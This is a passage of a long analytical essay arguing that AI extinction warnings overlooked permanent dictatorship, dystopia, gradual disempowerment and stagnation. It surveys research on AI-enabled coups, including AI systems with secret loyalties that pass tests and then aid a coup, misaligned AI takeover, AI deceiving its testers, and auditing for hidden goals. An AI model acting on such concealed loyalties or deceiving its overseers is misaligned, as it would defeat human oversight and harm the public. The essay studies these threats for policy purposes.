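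Critics who think talk of extinction drew attention away from other dangers often cite a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave to the European Parliament in September 2023. She repeated the CAIS statement's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI", and Bareis and colleagues treat this as a sign that the idea was already shaping policy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, adds that seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed for themselves. He argues that the companies talked up future catastrophes so that politicians would worry less about documented harms, which the European Union's AI Act was about to regulate.

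The speech shows how widely the sentence had spread in less than four months. It is weak evidence that talk of extinction drew attention away from other dangers, because the EU agreed on the AI Act that December, and much of the law deals with ordinary uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Kayser-Bril also attributes the CAIS statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the idea came from Krueger, an academic, so the statement is a poor example of a strategy invented by companies.

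The Bletchley summit is stronger evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they didn't mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that existing international bodies and national governments could deal with those better. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies and governments do deal with them.

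Just before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. The signatories complained that the summit had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and pointed to people who had already lost jobs or been refused loans because of an algorithm. At this one event, extinction and related dangers took up time that the campaigners wanted for other subjects.

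But without the alarm about extinction, there might have been no summit at which to discuss fairness. The governments that met there listed bias and privacy in their declaration. In the same week, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Organised campaigners against present harms were able to use the new interest in AI, and did so.

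No one campaigned in this way about the risks of permanent dictatorship and gradual disempowerment. The unions and rights groups spoke for people whom AI was already hurting, and the best-known researchers who worried about humanity's future mostly talked about extinction or loss of control. At Bletchley, the natural place to discuss the risk of a dictatorship that nobody could remove was the roundtable on democracy and rights, where the other problems were ones that a later government could fix.

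Governments also moved away from existential risks at the next big summit, in Paris in 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. If talk of extinction had been keeping the other permanent outcomes off the agenda, this shift should have made room for them. But ministers who found extinction too speculative were unlikely to warn about permanent dictatorship instead, and Brookings approved of the shift because it left more time for urgent problems.

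## What does a warning about extinction miss about dystopia?

Nick Bostrom explained permanent dystopia to a general audience in one sentence. When the British magazine UnHerd asked him in November 2023 what "existential risk" meant, he mentioned extinction and then "some kind of global totalitarian surveillance dystopia that you could never overthrow". People who fear dystopia as well as extinction will want to know who controls an AI system, not only whether it is dangerous, and they may oppose measures that people who fear only extinction support.

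### Why a dictatorship with AI might last

Dictators have always needed people to fire on crowds, open people's mail and keep the power stations running, and any of those people may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could free a plotter from this dependence, even in an established democracy. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey one person instead of the law. The head of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, which would pass every test and then help their maker in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design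 to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

Secret loyalties could also spread, as Hadshar explained in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. If AI systems help to build their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on until one of its descendants is running part of an army. Outsiders might not detect this if their own AI systems are much less advanced than the ones they are checking.

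A ruler with enough AI would have less to fear from the public. Strikes and uprisings work because governments need people's labour and can't easily fight them all, but Hadshar pointed out that strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, since productive workers pay more tax. That reason would weaken if AI companies provided nearly all the revenue.

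Surveillance would get cheaper too. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informants in a country of 16 million, and still couldn't listen to everyone. AI systems can transcribe calls, read messages and recognise faces for a small fraction of what a human officer costs, so a government could watch the whole population instead of just suspects.

Dictators also die, and their successors often change course. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death. A ruler who built his values into the AI systems running the state could prevent this, because software doesn't age and the systems could check their copies against the original. Finally, other countries sometimes remove a regime that its own people can't. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in less than four years before Vietnam's army drove them from power in 1979.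 No outside army could remove a government that ruled the whole world.

Several of these steps could fail. 80,000 Hours concedes that a coup in one country would fall far short of control of the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a shorter route, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) improves its systems so quickly that it can stop everyone else through sabotage, persuasion or force. The project could still hand power back, but nobody could make it do so. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on progress being very fast and concentrated in one place.

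Permanence is the hardest part to establish. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century might be the most important in history, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He was writing about societies staying stable for billions of years, which is a much stronger claim than AI helping a dictator. A regime that lasted a thousand years would ruin about forty generations, but humanity could recover afterwards, so it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

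Much of the detailed work on AI and coups also comes from a few people, several of them at Forethought, so its conclusions have had less independent criticism than the arguments about extinction. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent extreme concentrations of power through AI, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

### A dystopia doesn't need a dictator

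Ord divided unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds, depending on whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on dystopia gives examples of each.

In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real one on a smaller scale. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worried mainly about this kind.

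In an *undesired* dystopia, people are trapped in a system that none of them wants. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates this, but the first to stop would die. Military AI could do something similar to governments. Each might prefer to leave decisions about war to humans, but hand those decisions to machines for fear of reacting more slowly than its enemies. Removing a ruler wouldn't end such a system, since no ruler is keeping it in place.

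In a *desired* dystopia, most people want the system and are wrong to. Bostrom imagined people handing over the world to AI agents, or to digital copies of themselves, that turn out to feel nothing. The economy would flourish and its inhabitants would insist that their lives were good, but they would be unable to enjoy them. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might not object to this outcome.

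Hadshar gave a more ordinary example in an interview with 80,000 Hours that falls somewhere between the enforced and desired kinds. In this scenario, AI makes people rich, and they vote for whichever candidate offers the nicest benefits, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. The voters want the money, but many might reject the arrangement if they understood it.

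A law that stopped anyone from building an AI capable of killing everyone could still leave people exposed to all three kinds of dystopia. To prevent an enforced dystopia, a country needs limits on who can command its AI systems. To escape an undesired one, rivals need agreements that they can trust one another to keep. The best protection against a desired dystopia is probably time for people to argue about what they value before anyone makes an irreversible choice.

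### One AI project or several?

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their most advanced AI work into a single project. This would appeal to anyone worried about extinction, because competing companies have a reason to skimp on safety and a single project would have no competitors at home. It could also have better security, making it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. That might keep terrorists from getting a system capable of designing a deadly virus. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, accepts that rival developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

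Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) found these benefits less certain than they look. Combining the West's computers might extend America's lead over China, which would give it more time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's best AI chips. An American government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. And if the problem is that companies race each other, governments could regulate them without merging them.

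A single project would more clearly concentrate power. When several companies build AI, engineers at one have the expertise to discover a secret loyalty in another's system and a reason to expose it. Companies also have to sell their best systems to keep their customers, so the public gets access to something close to the best AI. A single project wouldn't face that pressure, and it would probably work much more closely with the president.

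Better design could reduce the danger. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or ban the project from lobbying politicians and investing in the media. But Forethought had seen no plan that convincingly explained what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power. It tentatively concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good by concentrating power. However, it called its paper a rough research note and thought nobody should be very confident either way.

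Forethought didn't put probabilities on any of this, but invented ones show how the choice can depend on which dangers people count. Suppose that with several projects there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of permanent dictatorship, and that merging them would change these to 7% and 8%. Someone who counts only extinction will support the merger, because it lowers that risk from 10% to 7%. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad will oppose it, because the total risk rises from 13% to 15%.

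More generally, let *d* be the loss from the dictatorship as a fraction of the loss from extinction. The merger is worthwhile only if

3 > 5*d*

or in other words if *d* is below 0.6. A dictatorship that met the stricter of Greaves's two thresholds for an existential catastrophe, 90% of the loss from extinction, would therefore be a reason to reject this merger.

An international project could divide control among several governments. In a podcast from Forethought, Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discussed versions led by the United Nations or by an American coalition. One model was Intelsat, an organisation through which governments jointly built a network of communications satellites. The rules on membership and voting would determine whether one member could take the project over. They would therefore be the most important part of the treaty for someone who feared dictatorship, though someone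 who only wanted to end the race between countries might see them as administrative details.

### Secrecy and export controls

Governments often keep dangerous technology secret, and anyone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus has a reason to want AI kept secret too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would make competitors race harder. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he explained why he had changed his mind.

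Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a major new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the system could be trusted. Kokotajlo thought they would probably conclude that it was safe when it wasn't. If it turned out to be obedient, the same small group could use it to take over the government.

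He no longer thought it was enough for good people to get there first. They might have made reckless decisions on the way and fear being put on trial if they gave up power, so they might ask the AI how to avoid that. He also expected the project's leaders to tell the president early. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

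Kokotajlo compared this with the Manhattan Project, which hid from Congress, which might have cut its funding, but failed to hide from Soviet spies. This is only one case, and modern security may be better or worse, but secrecy has often worked better against a government's own citizens than against a determined foreign power.

Under his alternative, companies would publish how capable their internal systems were and why they believed them safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers could test the systems under close monitoring, but terrorists wouldn't get the weights. He accepted that some bad actors would learn things sooner. The conflict over secrecy is therefore mostly between preventing misuse and preventing dictatorship. People who fear that AI itself will cause extinction should mostly agree with people who fear dictators, since both want more outsiders to examine the systems.

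Export controls on advanced chips are harder to judge. A country that stops its rivals from buying chips may gain a longer lead, which it could use to slow down and make its systems safer. It may also keep a powerful tool of repression away from a foreign dictator. But it leaves more of the world's computing power at home, where its own leaders could misuse it. 80,000 Hours suggests, among other measures, building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no single country controls most of the capacity to run AI. A government could follow that advice and still refuse to sell chips to its rivals. Someone worried only about extinction might see no reason to exempt allies from the controls.

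### Does preventing an AI takeover come first?

If Yudkowsky is right that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, that includes anyone who hoped to use it to become a dictator. Ruling through AI requires systems that obey someone, so it seems sensible to prevent AI from taking over first and deal later with the risk that its owners will use it to seize power.

This is a good argument for anyone who thinks that AI systems will almost certainly disobey. For everyone else, the problem is that making AI more obedient also makes it more useful to a dictator. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will do what its operators want, and a 20% chance that obedient AI will lead to a permanent dictatorship. The risk of AI takeover is then 50% and the risk of dictatorship is 10%. If researchers raise the chance of obedience to 90%, and nobody does anything about who gives the orders, the risk of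 takeover falls to 10% but the risk of dictatorship rises to 18%.

The researchers would still have done a lot of good by cutting the total risk from 60% to 28%. But dictatorship would be the larger remaining danger, and it might be too late to do much about it, because governments and companies would already have decided who trained the systems and who commanded them. The researchers would also have removed a deterrent to coups, since a plotter who suspects his AI might turn on him has a reason not to try one.

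The two dangers can also be linked. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that attempting such a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI (one that doesn't share its makers' aims) to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If so, preventing coups also helps prevent AI takeover, and there is less reason to prioritize one over the other.

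Many measures reduce both risks. Auditors may find an AI system's hidden goals whether those goals arose by accident in training or were planted by an executive. Better security inside a company makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model and for insiders to tamper with one. Slower progress would give researchers time to fix mistakes and make it less likely that one developer would get too far ahead for anyone to restrain. But somebody would have to enforce the slowdown, and Dean Ball objected to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* because the enforcer might itself become dangerously powerful.

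| Measure | Risk of extinction or AI takeover | Risk of permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Merging Western AI projects | Unclear, since China may speed up | Rises |
| Developing AGI in secret | Lower from terrorists, higher from misaligned AI | Rises |
| Limiting chip exports | May fall, if the leading country uses its lead to slow down | May fall abroad and rise at home |
| Auditing AI systems for hidden goals | Falls | Falls, if the auditors are independent |
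| Reporting capabilities to the public | Probably falls | Falls |
| Letting anyone download the best models | Rises, because terrorists can use them too | Probably falls |
| Giving officials more control over AI companies | Probably falls | Lower from executives, higher from officials |

The last row shows why "government should control this" is an incomplete answer. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about oversight, which could stop an executive from seizing power but make it easier for an official to do so. The auditors in the fourth row matter for the same reason. An audit run by the president's office might catch a misaligned AI, but it wouldn't protect against a president who wanted the AI to be loyal to him.

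The reply is right that much of the work to prevent extinction and dystopia overlaps. A campaigner who asked only for audits and public reporting could warn of extinction alone without doing much harm to efforts to prevent dystopia. But the reply fails for decisions about who owns and commands AI, because people who fear only extinction may choose the arrangement most useful to a dictator.

80,000 Hours warns that talking publicly about dictatorship could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which everyone tries to seize power before somebody else does. So it prefers the phrase "power concentration" to "power grabs", and recommends public work on safeguards over detailed accounts of how a coup might succeed. This is a reasonable argument for careful wording but a weak one for saying nothing, since ambitious people can probably think of using AI to gain power without help, and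 voters can't object to a danger they have never heard of. Nothing suggests that this concern influenced the warnings of 2023.

### When survival could be worse

A dictatorship could be worse than extinction, although the calculation about merging AI projects assumed it would be at most as bad. If enough people, animals or conscious machines suffered badly enough for long enough, the future would be worse than an empty one, and *d* would be greater than 1. Researchers call the risks of such futures "suffering risks" or "s-risks". A 2017 report by the Global Priorities Project, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Finland's foreign ministry concluded that a long future under a brutal world regime "could arguably be worse than complete extinction". A BBC article that Annabaa (2020) republished quoted that line and described global totalitarianism as still a niche subject of research.

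Who takes power might matter a lot. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (January 2025), Davidson leaned towards thinking a human would rule worse than an AI. The people most willing to seize the world are unlikely to be the kindest, and some humans enjoy cruelty or want revenge. An AI with strange goals might waste the future, but it would have no obvious reason to torment anyone. Davidson also noted that companies train AI systems to behave decently, whereas evolution often rewarded human selfishness.

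He raised some good objections himself. People know roughly how much human values vary but not how much the values of future AI systems will, so the worst AI might be worse than the worst human. Companies increasingly train AI systems to finish tasks, which rewards success more than kindness. And a dictator whose position was completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents, though he might still do it out of spite.

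The good behavior of chatbots in 2025 is weak evidence about how an AI that had seized the world would act, because the takeover would itself show that some of its training had failed. The argument about cruelty is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI being nice. An indifferent AI could easily kill everyone, but an AI ruler that wanted people to suffer would have to keep them alive.

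## What does it miss about gradual loss and stagnation?

Humanity could also lose control of its future without any person or machine trying to seize it. The CAIS statement left out this outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four co-authors, gives the fullest account of how it could happen. Krueger had started the CAIS statement.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

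Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they have always needed people. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a religion needs believers to pass it on, so it would eventually die out if it ruined all of them.

AI could end this dependence one sensible decision at a time. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI systems that cost less and make fewer mistakes. Its rivals have to do the same or lose customers. Once most industries have followed, wages make up a small part of the economy, so companies earn less by selling to households and more by selling to one another and to the state. Managers lose their jobs next, because they can't check the machines' decisions fast enough.

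These changes could reinforce one another, as Kulveit et al. (2025) argued in *Position*, a conference version of the paper. People who no longer earn much can't fund a party or threaten a strike. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has little reason to tax them harder for the voters' benefit. If AI systems also produce most of the news and entertainment, voters may not want a change. Humans could then permanently lose their influence, which Kulveit et al. count as an existential catastrophe.

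All of this can happen while every AI system, including the insurer's, does exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore thought that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, and wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Does an existential catastrophe need a date?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already challenged the assumption that an existential catastrophe must be sudden in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She distinguished *decisive* risks, which come from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI wiping people out, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses permanently after a final shock.

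In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has worn away people's trust in their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. A world not already weakened by these problems might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one markets crash and people riot. Countries are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

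Unlike gradual disempowerment, the collapse Kasirzadeh describes ends in a disaster that everyone would notice. She also has to explain why nobody could rebuild afterwards. She answered that the modern world is far more interconnected than the civilisations that fell before it, and pointed out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse might spread around the world, but not why it would be permanent.

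Ord disagreed with her about suddenness. Kasirzadeh quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which he says by "catastrophe" he means "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that adds up to something bad. But he didn't require the harm to come quickly. Convergence Analysis quotes him on climate change, where he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the disaster comes much later. So he could count gradual disempowerment as an existential catastrophe if it had a point of no return.

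A gradual loss of control might have no decisive moment. Suppose that each year of growing dependence on AI removes 5% of whatever chance people still have of taking back control. After sixty years, less than 5% of the original chance is left (0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046). The chance would fall below half its original level in the fourteenth year, but nothing special would have happened that year. Christiano once described a similar future, in which there might not be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". If Ord's condition excludes a loss like this, it seems better to drop the condition than to ignore the loss.

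### Which warning signs does "extinction" hide?

The CAIS statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which have a beginning and a death toll. Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change suits gradual loss better, since each tonne of carbon dioxide does almost no harm by itself. Similarly, when an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI, nobody dies, and newspapers will probably report it as business news.

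Someone who fears only extinction will want to know whether an AI system can design a virus, break into a power station or deceive the people testing it. A system found unable to do any of these things could still replace workers whose labour gave them influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many actors. It concludes that much of its management must happen "downstream", by controlling how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their basic needs.

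The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests some other things to measure:

| What has needed people | What it needed them for | Signs that the need is fading |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | Work and spending | Wages are a shrinking share of national income, and households are a shrinking share of companies' customers |
| The state | Taxes, administration and defence | Taxes on pay bring in less of the revenue, and officials seldom overrule an AI system's advice |
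| Culture | Creating ideas and passing them on | AI systems write more of what people read, and people spend more of their time talking to them |

None of these signs proves much alone. Norway's government gets a large share of its revenue from oil and gas, which take few workers to produce, and it is still a healthy democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's other work. A country that showed all the signs together would have more reason to worry.

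Campaigners against present harms already collect some of this evidence, such as on job losses and on automated decisions that nobody checks. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that such concerns were "different" from his own because they weren't "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks separating the two so sharply is a mistake, because harms that each look minor may together weaken a society. She would keep central control over the most advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons. She would also add a network of watchdogs for different sectors that share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

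### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complained that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group had included only feedback that makes things worse. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects more such conflict between people who make their living from the AI industry and people who have lost work to it. Many of those who lost work would be skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier displaced workers did.

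He also doubted that every country would end up in the same place. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party controls AI tightly, and the United States leaves much more to companies. AI would therefore spread at different speeds, and some societies might stop in time.

This is a good reason to doubt that the process would go smoothly, but not that it would happen. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Resistance would also get harder over time as strikes became less effective. Competition could force the slower countries to catch up if governments that relied fully on AI became richer and better armed.

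Jedlička's most useful point is that people may react to AI long before it has the effects they fear, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If so, a warning about gradual loss could help prevent it by prompting people to defend their influence while they still have some. A warning that mentions only extinction gives them no reason to do that.

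One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote online that much of it was plausible, but that the pressures it describes were more likely to put power into the hands of a few people, or of misaligned AI systems, than to take it from everyone. That seems right for at least the early stages, since somebody will own the AI companies. The danger would then be closer to dictatorship, and limiting who can command AI systems would help more than protecting jobs.

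Another critic asked why people with wise and loyal AI advisers wouldn't ask them how to avoid the problem. One of the paper's co-authors replied that companies and government agencies, rather than individuals, build and run most AI systems, and that these institutions serve people less faithfully than they appear to. Someone else imagined the adviser politely telling its user that the answer was massive government reform, then declining to help with anything that might destabilise the government.

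A third reader wondered whether a slow, peaceful transfer of power to AI might be good from an impartial point of view. It might be, if the AI systems had lives worth living and people were content. But nobody knows how to check whether an AI system has a life worth living, and nobody could undo the transfer if it turned out badly.

### The case for leaving gradual loss out

A defender of the CAIS statement could say that gradual disempowerment would probably end in extinction anyway. People need land, food and energy, and if the economy no longer needed people, all three might be more profitable in other uses. Kulveit and his co-authors thought gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction or something similar. The pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also reaches the point where people can't afford what they need to survive.

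If that is right, "extinction" describes how the process ends. But it draws attention to the last stage, when people are already too poor and powerless to do anything. They would have had to act decades earlier, while they were still comfortable.

A second defence is that other disasters may come first. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post that strongly supports the argument, concedes that things could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically", especially if the first superintelligent AI is misaligned. Gradual loss matters most if humanity survives those threats. A campaigner who expects superintelligence within a few years could reasonably decide to deal with the faster dangers first.

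Gradual loss is also harder to prove. Kasirzadeh considered the objection that nobody could keep track of so many small disruptions, and replied that admitting the complexity would help researchers design better monitoring. That may be true eventually, but she left open how to set the thresholds for raising the alarm. In 2023, nobody could have given a minister a number for how much human influence was left or how fast it was falling.

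The lack of a remedy is a weaker excuse for the omission, because experts can warn of a danger before they know how to prevent it. Nobody had a convincing plan to prevent gradual disempowerment, but the CAIS statement didn't offer a plan to prevent extinction either.

### Could a pause become permanent?

None of the seven main warnings of 2023 mentioned permanent stagnation. It is the outcome that warnings of extinction are most likely to help cause, because people frightened enough to stop AI might never allow it to start again.

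Bostrom was worried about this by late 2023. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* quoted his fear of a "social stampede to say negative things about AI", although he thought the level of concern was still slightly too low. He also said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on his UnHerd interview, people who worry about existential risk commonly share this opinion and believe that the world could overreact but probably won't. They may have left stagnation out of their warnings because they thought it unlikely.

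Others took the possibility more seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. One estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

Some temporary bans become permanent. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the three-month moratorium on nuclear power that Germany announced in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause might become permanent too, for two reasons. If an AI system can hide its intentions, nobody may ever be able to prove that it is safe. And if computers keep improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap once it ends, so every year of waiting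 would make governments more nervous about ending it.

A pause of several decades still isn't permanent stagnation. A permanent ban would have to keep working as AI became cheaper to train. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Researchers also keep finding ways to train AI with less computation, often in small experiments that are hard to police. The same participant concluded that governments could probably keep AI paused for more than a few decades only by building a global police state.

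This makes permanent stagnation less likely than it first appears, because people would find ways around an ordinary ban. It also means that a permanent ban would probably come with a dictatorship that nobody could remove. One reply in the debate agreed that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal, but denied that campaigning for a pause in general created much risk of totalitarianism. According to Astral Codex Ten, the participants broadly accepted that a pause would apply to the largest models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Even if governments never lifted such a ban, people could still develop medicines and build better batteries. The ban would amount to permanent stagnation only if humanity could never develop far without more advanced AI.

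Advocates of a pause answer more simply that extinction is permanent, whereas governments can end a pause. An old calculation by Bostrom supports them. If a good future would last a billion years, starting it ten million years late loses only 1% of it. A delay that long would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a delay of fifty years would lose almost none of that future.

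By the same arithmetic, if permanent stagnation would be as great a loss as extinction, a pause that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point isn't worth having when it creates more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of never ending. Advocates therefore need to show that governments could lift a pause and probably would. The *Statement on Superintelligence* at least set conditions for lifting its prohibition, though scientists might never reach the broad agreement it requires. Even a short pause can't be reversed for some people, because they will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Bostrom's calculation gives those deaths almost no weight beside the billion years.

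### How much could the survivors lose?

Extinction and permanent stagnation are both near-total losses on this way of counting. MacAskill has argued that humanity could avoid both and still miss most of what it might have had. His essay series *Better Futures* (Forethought, August 2025), written with some help from co-authors, compares two priorities for people who want a good future, making survival more likely and making the future better if humanity survives.

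The first essay, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, uses a simple model. Let *S* be the chance that humanity survives this century, and *F* the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best future that could realistically happen. The expected value of the future is then roughly

*S* × *F*

MacAskill's illustration, which he says is close to his own views, sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, so the future has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise that value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Keeping survival at 80% but making the surviving future the best possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

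In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell tried other numbers. The table adds them to the original example.

| Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best possible future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
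| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill uses "survival" to mean avoiding any outcome that leaves the future with almost no value, so 36 doesn't measure the importance of everything the CAIS statement left out. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that if a worthless superintelligence took power and kept people alive, that would count as failing to survive. Permanent stagnation might count too, since one planet at today's level could be worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible future, which is roughly Forethought's cutoff. The calculation therefore groups several non-extinction outcomes with extinction. The other side of the calculation includes pleasant futures that fall far short of what was possible, which hardly anyone would call a catastrophe.

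The 10% is also a guess. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse support it by arguing that the value of a future depends on getting many separate things right. If ten factors multiply together and humanity achieves 80% on each, it gets only about 11% of the possible value (0.8<sup>10</sup>). But the result depends heavily on the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of them, the average future could be worth almost nothing compared with the best one, so working on anything except the future's quality would look pointless. The same critic objects that the model doesn't allow negative factors, although people could easily create a future worse than an empty universe.

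MacAskill says the argument doesn't work for someone with a very high p(doom). In the formula, the two gains are equal when *S* equals *F*, so if a surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, survival is the bigger problem only when p(doom) is above 90%. Yudkowsky would probably put it that high, but most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys would not.

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that survival may be much easier to influence than how good the future is. A company can pay for alignment research, and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, without anyone else's agreement. Settling the legal rights of AI systems or the ownership of other solar systems would probably take international law. Some of those questions will also arise so late that AI systems will do most of the work on them, which may make anything people do now irrelevant. With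 the 80% and 10% figures, survival should come first if the effort needed to remove 1% of the risk to survival would instead close less than 1/36 of 1% of the gap between the expected future and the best one.

MacAskill and Trammell have a partial reply, based on which worlds need saving. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible one, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average the risk is 20% and the future is worth 10%, as before. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was the badly run one, since 38 out of every 40 catastrophes happen there. The future they have saved is therefore worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% average across both worlds.

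Public opinion makes the comparison harder to settle. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. Forethought sees no comparable demand for avoiding subtler failures, such as a moral mistake that nobody notices for thousands of years. MacAskill takes this as evidence that those failures are neglected, but he and Trammell admit that the lack of demand might also make them harder to fix. People already want to stay alive, but a campaigner warning the public about the subtler failures would first have to persuade them to care.
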